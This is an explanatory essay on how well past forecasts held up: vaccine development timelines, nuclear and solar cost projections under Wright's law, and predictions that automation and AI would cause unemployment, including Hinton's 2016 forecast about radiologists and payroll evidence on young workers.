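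Governments also paid to remove delays. A company normally waits for good trial results before it builds a factory, because it would lose the money if the vaccine failed. If the trial and the factory each take a year, doing both at once saves a year. With public money, companies could afford to build before the results came in. The US government made a deal with AstraZeneca in May 2020 and gave Moderna $472 million in July, as Moderna's final-stage trial began. As with the nuclear reactor, the arrival date depended partly on how badly governments wanted the vaccines.

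They could also back many vaccines at once. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* gives historical failure rates of 42% in final-stage trials and 15% at approval, so a product in those trials has about a 49% chance of being approved. Three COVID-19 vaccines had reached that stage when Kane and colleagues ran their survey. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.51³, or about 87%. The true figure was probably lower, since all three could have failed for the same reason, but another 19 candidates were in earlier trials. The surveyed experts gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail, close to the historical rate of 42%. That was a reasonable forecast for one trial, but much too pessimistic as an estimate of the chance that no vaccine would succeed.

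Kane and colleagues had warned in 2020 that past experience might be a poor guide. Earlier vaccines had taken 15 years or more, but their experts expected the public to have a vaccine about 20 months after scientists published the virus's sequence. The actual wait was about 16 months, so the experts had slightly underestimated how much faster this effort would be.

The pooled forecasts from 2020 underestimated how well the approved vaccines would work. However, most of the experts whom McDonnell and colleagues interviewed correctly expected that the first vaccines would not end the pandemic on their own. The vaccines saved more than 14 million lives in their first year of use, but vaccinated people could still catch the virus and pass it on.

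## Nuclear power and solar panels: forecasts of cost and growth

In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expected the world to have about ten times as much nuclear power in 2000 as it did. Energy modellers later made the opposite error about solar panels, whose cost fell nearly six times as fast in the 2010s as they had projected on average. In both cases, cost and growth affected each other, because a cheaper technology sells more, and manufacturers often learn to make it more cheaply as they sell more. This feedback can turn a small error about cost into a large error about how much people will build.

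### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made the best-known forecast about nuclear power. He told a meeting of science writers that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. He gave no price or date, and he didn't say what would generate the electricity.

People still dispute what Strauss meant. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, argued that he meant fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei, but could not say so because the AEC's fusion programme was secret. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, disagrees. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest fusion, and the speech dealt with fission, which ordinary reactors use. Days later, when reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic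 piles", an early name for fission reactors, Strauss said that power too cheap to meter might be "close at hand". In 1955, when he revealed the fusion programme, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect. Wellock's reading is convincing, because Strauss would hardly have called fusion close at hand a year earlier.

The speech is poor evidence of what experts generally believed. Strauss said that he was speaking for himself, and electricity companies quickly disowned the phrase. The president of a Cleveland company called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel cuts the bill by only a fifth, since the company must still pay for its power stations and wires. Even a flat fee without meters would have to cover those costs.

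### Official projections for 2000

The official projections of the 1970s are better evidence, because agencies prepared them for planning and gave figures that can be checked. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, reviewed the main ones for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1975. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, by Gielecki and Hewlett, cites an earlier forecast by the US Atomic Energy Commission, and the IAEA published lower figures around 1980. The table compares these forecasts with actual capacity in 2000, as reported by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences for the United States and the IAEA for the world. Capacity is the most power that plants can deliver at once, and one gigawatt (GW) is roughly the capacity of a large reactor.

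| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Area | Forecast for 2000 (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | 1972 | United States | 825 to 1,500 | 98 |
| AEC | 1974 | United States | 850 to 1,400 | 98 |
| AEC | 1974 | World | 2,450 to 3,950 | 351 |
| IAEA | 1974, revised | World | 3,600 most likely, 5,300 maximum | 351 |
| IAEA | About 1980 | World | 1,030 to 1,650 | 351 |

The IAEA already expected nuclear growth to slow sharply when it forecast 3,600 GW of world capacity by 2000. Capacity had grown by about 29% a year, from 7.1 GW in 1965 to 92 GW in 1975, and reaching the forecast required about 16% a year. Actual growth was about 5.5% a year, and over 25 years that difference compounded, leaving capacity in 2000 at about a tenth of the forecast.

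Their ranges were also too narrow, as they could have seen from past forecasts. Goodman and Krymm list successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The figure rose from 40 GW in the 1962 forecast to 151 GW in the 1971 forecast, then fell to 102 GW in the 1974 forecast. The highest was almost four times the lowest, for a date less than twenty years away. Yet the AEC's highest figure for the United States in 2000 was only 1.65 times its lowest.

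Forecasters also expected people to use far more electricity than they did. Before the oil crisis of 1973–74, they believed consumption in mature industrial countries would keep growing by 7–8% a year for the rest of the century. At 7.5% a year it would grow sixfold in 25 years, while at 3% it would only double. French planners assumed demand would double every ten years, according to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power. The 1973 report that launched France's main reactor programme forecast demand of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, about 75% more than the country used that year.

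The oil crisis seemed to strengthen the case for nuclear power. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most a quarter as much as oil for the same electricity. But interest rates were high, which matters most for plants that cost a lot to build and little to run. Goodman and Krymm also listed safety, licensing and public opposition as obstacles, and admitted that nobody could quantify several of these. For their maximum of 5,300 GW, they assumed that the obstacles specific to nuclear power would disappear, yet their most likely figure was only about a third lower. They knew about the main obstacles but greatly underestimated their effect.

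By 2000 some forecasters had become too pessimistic. World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* records that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, then projected that the world's nuclear capacity would fall to 323 GW by 2020. Instead, capacity grew slowly, to 377 GW at the end of 2024, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*.

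### Why nuclear plants became more expensive

American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, but Gielecki and Hewlett, writing in 1994, report that the last order came in 1978. Demand had slowed, costs were rising, and few communities wanted a plant nearby. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so it cannot explain why orders stopped, although the stricter rules that followed kept some existing reactors out of service for longer.

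Early prices were also a poor guide to the cost of later plants, because Westinghouse and General Electric sold a number of plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs themselves. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a study from the 1970s, called the industry's history a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story".

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of data on American nuclear plants and found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first ones. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. They concluded that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings, the thick structures around reactors.

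France seemed to have avoided many of the American problems, with centralized decisions, standardized designs, stable regulation and fairly short construction times. Even so, Grubler found in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) that reactors completed after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per megawatt, adjusted for inflation, as those of 1974. He called this "negative learning by doing" because costs rose as builders gained experience.

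The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power, disputes the idea that nuclear construction inherently becomes more expensive as builders gain experience. Its *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls this "an extraordinary claim", since people rarely get worse at a task by practising it. Jessica Lovering and two colleagues there (2016) collected construction costs from seven countries and found that the American and French pattern was not universal, as costs fell in South Korea. Two economists who re-examined the French programme found that builders learned when they repeated the same reactor model.

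These findings are consistent with each other if builders learn from repeating a design but lose much of the benefit when they move to a larger or more complex one. A forecaster in 1975 who expected experience to make reactors cheaper was therefore assuming that utilities would keep ordering the same plant. That assumption was partly a forecast of how utilities and regulators would behave, and it was wrong in the United States and France.

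### The planning fallacy and reference class forecasting

Forecasters also underestimate the cost of individual plants. This is an example of what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, which also affects clinical trials. Planners usually add up the tasks they can foresee, so their estimates leave out unforeseen problems, as the shuttle's risk assessments did.

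Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed a remedy from Kahneman and Tversky's work, called reference class forecasting. The planner follows three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar finished projects.
2. Find out how far their final costs exceeded the estimates.
3. Adjust the new estimate according to that record and how much risk of an overrun is acceptable.

Suppose engineers estimate that a plant will cost £5 billion. Suppose also that half the projects in a reference class of similar plants overran by more than 60%, and one in five by more than 150%. A budget of £8 billion would then have an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £12.5 billion would have an 80% chance. The planner doesn't need to know what will go wrong, so the method can allow for problems the engineers left out of their estimate, if they are of the kind that caused past overruns.

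In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report average cost overruns of 120% for nuclear plants and 1% for solar projects. A planner who treated all power stations as one class would combine projects with very different cost records.

Reference class forecasting can correct the budget for one project, but it won't necessarily predict how a technology's cost will change over decades. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost of most technologies has stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. A forecaster who used all energy technologies as the reference class in 2010 would have expected little change in solar costs. A better forecast required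 noticing that solar panels belonged to a small group of technologies whose costs had fallen steadily for decades.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something falls in a regular way as manufacturers produce more of it:

unit cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Cumulative production is the total number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of the total multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, which is the percentage fall with each doubling, is therefore:

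learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is about 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. A panel that cost £100 would then cost £80 after one doubling and £64 after two. After ten doublings it would cost about £11, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.107. But ten doublings would multiply the total number of panels ever made by 1,024. If factories made the same number every year, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, so the cost would fall more slowly.

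Moore's law, in its general form, is a simpler alternative in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production. It is hard to distinguish from Wright's law while production grows steadily. Way and colleagues report that solar energy production grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. If cumulative production grows at that rate and the learning rate is 20%, Wright's law implies that costs fall by about 11% a year, close to the long-run fall of about 10% a year that they report.

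The choice matters to a government deciding whether to subsidize panels. Under Moore's law it could wait for them to become cheaper, but under Wright's law somebody has to buy panels before the cost falls. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law but note that costs fall because of research and effort, which tend to grow along with experience, rather than directly because of experience itself.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on data from 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Later researchers tested Wright's law on 50 technologies. They chose past dates, fitted the law only to data from before each date, and compared about 6,000 forecasts with what happened. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted, even for forecasts twenty years ahead.

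That is a strong record, but in their own test of the law on solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), Way and colleagues used actual production figures from the years being forecast. The test therefore shows how well the law predicts cost when production is known. A forecaster in 2010 also had to predict production, which the nuclear forecasters had got wrong.

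### How modellers underestimated solar power

Way and colleagues compared solar costs with 2,905 projections from nine teams, whose models governments use to plan climate policy. On average, the teams projected that the cost of a solar installation would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and even the most optimistic projection was less than 6% a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. An installation that cost £100 in 2010 would have cost £77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and £54 at 6%. At the actual rate, it cost £20.

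The IEA also repeatedly projected solar costs well above the long-run trend. Way and colleagues find that both the IEA and the climate modellers have consistently underestimated how much solar and wind power people would build. Both groups made better projections for established fuels.

Modellers reply that their figures are projections, not forecasts. The World Nuclear Association describes the IEA's two main scenarios as exploratory. In one of them, the IEA works out what would happen under current policies. If governments then introduce new subsidies and people build more panels than projected, the scenario has not failed, because it assumed that policies would stay the same.

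This defence is reasonable for projections of how much solar power people would build, but weaker for projections of its cost. The cost projections that Way and colleagues plot were too high, even though they came from the scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest technical progress. A conditional projection can be tested when its conditions are roughly met or exceeded. Investors and ministers also need some forecast to plan around, and a projection that nobody should use as a forecast gives them little help.

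The modellers knew about Wright's law, and many built it into their models. But a model in which lower costs increase sales and higher sales reduce costs can show the world switching to solar power implausibly fast. Modellers prevented this by limiting how quickly people could install panels and by setting "floor costs" below which costs could never fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, which Way and colleagues say had no evidence behind them. Each limit had a sensible reason, but they all pushed the projections towards higher costs and slower growth.

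Concern for their reputations may also have discouraged experts from making bolder forecasts. Gambhir, who studies energy forecasts, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. Solar costs fell by 15% a year, which compounds to almost exactly 80% over ten years.

### Expert judgement against trend models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether experts could forecast energy costs better than simple formulas. It compared experts' earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws. Each forecast gave a range and a middle estimate, which the study checked against actual costs in 2019.

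The formulas' ranges, which were meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, did so much more often than the experts' ranges. The formulas' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, a climate research centre linked to one of the study's authors. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that experts' technology forecasts are often seriously overconfident.

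The comparison covers only six technologies, which share the same markets and policies, so the results are not independent. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that formulas always do better than experts. Both methods were too pessimistic, overestimating the 2019 cost of five of the six technologies. The researchers think this was probably because governments and markets changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither earlier costs nor expert opinion reflected.

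Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that onshore wind had a learning rate of 35–46% over five recent years, two to four times its long-term average. Most experts had not expected this, and a forecaster who relied on the long-term trend would have missed it too.

### Where trend models fail

Wright's law would have failed badly for nuclear power. Between 1955 and 2000, world nuclear capacity doubled more than fifteen times. If each doubling had cut the cost by 20%, it would have fallen by about 97%, but in the United States and France it rose. The law describes technologies that improve with experience, and a forecaster has to judge separately whether a new technology is one of them.

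Unit size helps explain the difference. The world had 438 working reactors at the end of 2000, while a gigawatt of solar power takes 2.5 million panels of 400 watts each. A panel factory can try a small change, see the result within days and, if the change works, apply it to every later panel. If it fails, the factory loses a batch. A reactor takes years to build, on a site with its own ground conditions and workforce. American utilities ordered about 200 reactors in nine years, roughly twice the number operating worldwide in 1970, so designers had to finalize many designs before earlier plants had run for long.

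*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to forecast costs using this difference. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much builders had to adapt them to each site, then estimated a learning rate from the answers. The resulting cost ranges overlapped by 83–100% with the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. Experts can apparently judge the features that affect learning, even though they forecast costs poorly when asked directly. The test covered only technologies whose history researchers already knew, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

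Even a technology that has improved steadily can depart from its trend. Solar prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon, the material in most panels, had become much more expensive. A short record makes the trend uncertain. Way and colleagues' forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers than for solar panels, though their wider ranges allowed for this. Growth also slows eventually as a market fills up, and it is hard to predict when. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, finds biases in the usual way of fitting the S-shaped curves that forecasters use to predict this slowdown.

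Nuclear companies now hope to make reactors more like solar panels by building small ones from factory-made modules. In the IAEA's latest projections, these small modular reactors provide 24% of new nuclear capacity by 2050 in the high case and 5% in the low case. Forecasters cannot use Wright's law to judge which case is more likely until companies have built enough of the reactors to reveal a cost trend.

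## Automation and jobs: forecasts of mass unemployment from 1964 to radiology

A forecaster can correctly predict what a machine will do, and how cheaply, but be wrong about what happens to the people who used to do the work. Forecasts of mass unemployment are effect forecasts, the hardest of the four kinds to judge. In 1964 a group of American intellectuals warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers were ending the need for human labour. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Computers did spread through the economy, and hospitals started using software that reads scans. But by 2026 the United States had far more jobs than in 1964 and more radiologists than in 2016.

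### The "Triple Revolution" memorandum

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum about upheavals in weapons, civil rights and automation. It used the term "cybernation" for automation that combined computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that such machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Since most people can buy goods only because they have jobs, the economy would lose its way of distributing what it made. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, whether or not they worked.

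The committee gave no date or figure for future unemployment, so nobody can test the forecast exactly. But its members wrote as if the change had already begun, and American unemployment had been above 5% for most of the previous six years.

Johnson already shared some of the worry. Two weeks earlier, in *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1964), he had asked Congress to set up a national commission on automation. Only two of its fourteen members were economists, according to The New York Review of Books, and one was Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, 1966), concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Output per hour had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, up from about 2% in earlier decades, but this was not the sharp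 break with the past that the committee had described.

The commission blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand. If each worker produces 3% more every year and the number of people who want work grows by 1.5%, output has to grow by about 4.5% to keep unemployment from rising. When spending grows more slowly than that, people lose jobs even if no machine has replaced them.

Unemployment fell to 5.0% by August 1964 and to 3.8% by February 1966, when the commission reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog. Automation continued during this period, but a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War raised demand, so the fall in unemployment supports the commission's diagnosis. The number of Americans with jobs roughly doubled, from about 69 million in 1964 to about 137 million in 2000, and the share of adults in work rose from 56% to 64%.

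Women account for that rise in the share. Among men aged 25 to 54, the share with jobs fell from about 94% in the mid-1960s to about 86% in 2019, and economists disagree about how much automation contributed. The commission had expected some workers to suffer even if total employment held up, and it too recommended a minimum income, along with public jobs for people who could not find other work.

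### Why automating a task need not eliminate a job

A job usually consists of several tasks, and a machine that takes over one of them leaves the worker with the rest. If a machine takes over a share s of the work, each worker can produce 1/(1 − s) times as much as before, so automating half of the work lets each worker produce twice as much. The employer can then cut staff, or keep the same staff and sell more.

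Which of these happens depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor A and the price falls in proportion. Economists use the elasticity of demand, written ε, for the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε stays constant, then:

new employment = old employment × A^(ε − 1)

If output per worker doubles, employment rises by 41% when ε is 1.5 and falls by 29% when ε is 0.5. The same machine can therefore create jobs in one industry and destroy them in another, so a forecaster cannot predict which will happen by studying only the machine.

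The elasticity can also change. The economist James Bessen found that during the nineteenth century machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of American weavers grew. This was because ordinary people had owned few clothes and bought many more as prices fell. Once they had plenty, cheaper cloth no longer increased sales by much, and further automation reduced the number of textile jobs.

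People also find work at tasks that did not exist before. David Autor, a labour economist, and his colleagues estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in kinds of job that had appeared since 1940. A forecaster in 1964 could list the jobs that computers threatened but not the jobs that would appear later, and leaving out future jobs makes a forecast too pessimistic. The shuttle's analysts also failed to list some risks, but their omissions made them too optimistic.

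### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bessen's best-known example, described in *Toil and Technology* (2015), is the cash machine. American banks began installing them in the 1970s and had about 400,000 by 2010. The machines took over tellers' most common task, handing out cash, and the average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes reduced the number of tellers in urban branches by only about 7% (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Tellers spent more of their time selling loans and other services, and after 2000 their total number grew slightly.

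Cash machines were only one reason banks opened more branches. In the 1980s and 1990s, governments also relaxed their limits on where banks could open them.

The number of tellers later fell, from about 600,000 around 2007 to about 350,000 in 2023, as customers began to bank online and by phone and banks closed branches. The cash machine had replaced one task within the branch, while the phone removed most reasons to visit. A 1975 forecast that machines would replace tellers would have looked wrong for more than thirty years and then increasingly right. The example shows that automation need not reduce employment, but that a later technology can reduce it even where an earlier one did not.

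### Why factories gained little from early electric motors

Even a technology that eventually transforms an industry may have little effect for decades. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric power. Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

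In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners packed the machines close to the shaft, often on several floors, and had to run the whole system even if only a few machines were in use. When they first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little.

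The larger gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of production, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this meant redesigning their factories, and owners had little reason to scrap buildings that still worked. David attributes about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of these smaller motors.

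David was trying to explain a puzzle that Solow, who had served on the automation commission, described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, even as firms bought computers in large numbers. Growth then rose to nearly 3% a year until about 2004, before falling back. David's comparison had suggested that gains might follow a delay, but it gave no way to predict how long they would last. The faster growth did not bring mass unemployment, and in 2000 American unemployment was at its lowest for thirty years.

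A forecaster who looks for a technology's effects too early may therefore find none and wrongly conclude that there will never be any. Some researchers expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons.

### What Hinton forecast about radiologists

Hinton helped develop neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he added that "It might be 10 years", which would extend the forecast to late 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, recalls that two other leading AI researchers were on stage with Hinton and neither objected.

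Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was a timing forecast about how well software would read scans by a given date. The advice to stop training radiologists also depended on an effect forecast, that hospitals would soon need fewer of them. Many people later treated the two as one. For example, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes him as having forecast that AI could do everything radiologists do.

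The prediction has partly come true. In her 2025 article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the researcher Deena Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 system that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Since then, companies have released software that beats radiologists in benchmark tests on hundreds of diseases, and the FDA has cleared more than 700 radiology products.

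But most of these products look for one condition in one type of scan. About 60% of them cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when a hospital uses software developed on another hospital's scans. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Software has overtaken radiologists on many separate questions, but nobody has shown that it can replace their judgement across the full range of scans.

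A benchmark score is only an indirect measure of how patients fare, and such scores misled doctors about earlier software too. In the 1990s, trials suggested that computer aids helped radiologists find breast cancer, and by 2010 American clinics used them on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that had adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Specialists using a computer aid found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while a separate group reading the same films without it found 68%. When the software missed a tumour, many users seem to have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

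### The number and pay of radiologists

All the available counts show growth in the number of American radiologists, but by different amounts. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports a rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* cites a study that found a rise of about 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, but only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. The two studies evidently count radiologists differently.

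These totals are a weak test of whether hospitals still want radiologists, because training takes years and most of today's radiologists chose their specialty long ago. Pay and vacancies respond faster. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Part of the long-term rise in pay is inflation. Mousa's earlier figure of $520,000 was 48% above the 2015 average, but American prices had risen by more than a third.

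Hospitals have also ignored Hinton's advice about training. They offered 1,478 radiology training posts in 2026, 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). But the Association of Program Directors in Radiology reports that the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology has fallen by 15.5% since 2023, though about 2,000 still applied for fewer than 1,300 posts. If fear of AI is putting students off, forecasts like Hinton's may be adding to the shortage of radiologists that makes those forecasts look wrong.

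### Why hospitals still need them

Mousa also points to regulation and insurance as obstacles to automating radiology. The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor. Such software must recognize and refuse any scan it cannot handle. Many malpractice insurers will not cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

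She also argues that reading scans is only part of the job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and more on other work, such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. In remarks that New Savanna (2025) reprints, Autor similarly says that forecasters often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do".

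Demand for scans may also grow enough to offset the time saved. If software took over all interpretation and nothing else, each radiologist could handle 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, times as many scans, so hospitals would need about 56% more scans to keep the same staff busy. Growth of that size has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists worked much faster, but doctors ordered more scans because the results came back sooner. Scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Better scanners also contributed to that growth.

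One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home, reading scans all day and rarely dealing with patients. For them, he thought, the rules on approval and payment explained more than rising demand did. The difference matters for the next forecast because a government can change a rule quickly. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, already believes that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece arguing against him.

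### What Hinton has said since

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarizes a talk in which he said he had been off by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years would move his date to about 2031.

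Hinton was more critical of himself in Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026). He called his forecast "a bad prediction" and said he had not realized that cheaper scans would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a single unusual case, a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a post where he only read scans. Hinton still expects AI to do nearly all the reading eventually, but he has largely withdrawn his forecast about employment, saying he did not know whether there would then be more radiologists or fewer.

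### Jobs that disappeared

Hinton expects call centres, by contrast, to lose jobs, because people will not complain much more about their bills when answering complaints becomes cheap. His interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple requests now let their staff spend longer on difficult ones.

Other occupations have already shrunk or vanished. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, compared with less than 2% today. Telephone operators are a closer parallel to the jobs that AI threatens. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied AT&T's introduction of mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women, and automation eliminated most of these jobs. Later generations of young women were just as likely to be employed, because there was more work for secretaries and waitresses.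 But a decade later, the women who had been operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Forecasters would have been right to predict lasting harm to the operators, but not mass unemployment.

### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence on AI and American employment so far comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of mass job losses among the 3.5 to 5 million workers a month they followed at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group by about 4%.

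Employment among workers aged 22 to 25, however, fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

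The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. A graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a programmer lowers one group's total and raises the other's. Overall employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by about 2%.

Many economists doubt that AI is the cause. Economists at Google blamed rising interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), and others have suggested remote work or disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table compares 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, a slightly different measure from the 19%. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

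| Factor allowed for | Estimated gap (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for interest rates hardly changes the gap, although the measure of exposure to them comes from other researchers' work on pre-2020 data and may fit office work poorly. Controlling for education shrinks the gap much more, for reasons that are unclear. If graduates have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, the lower estimates are better. But AI may be most useful for the kind of written, standardized knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect.

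The timing also fits more than one explanation. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, but that reversal doesn't explain the other 17, which came after ChatGPT's release.

The best evidence that AI is responsible is that the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use it to automate tasks. Where they mainly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. But the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points in a large government survey and 13 in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the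 AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they cannot yet say whether AI is the cause. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Whether the older pattern will hold

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has since said AI may also expand some kinds of work. The payroll data show no job losses on that scale so far, but the histories of bank tellers and the electric motor are reasons not to treat an early result as final.

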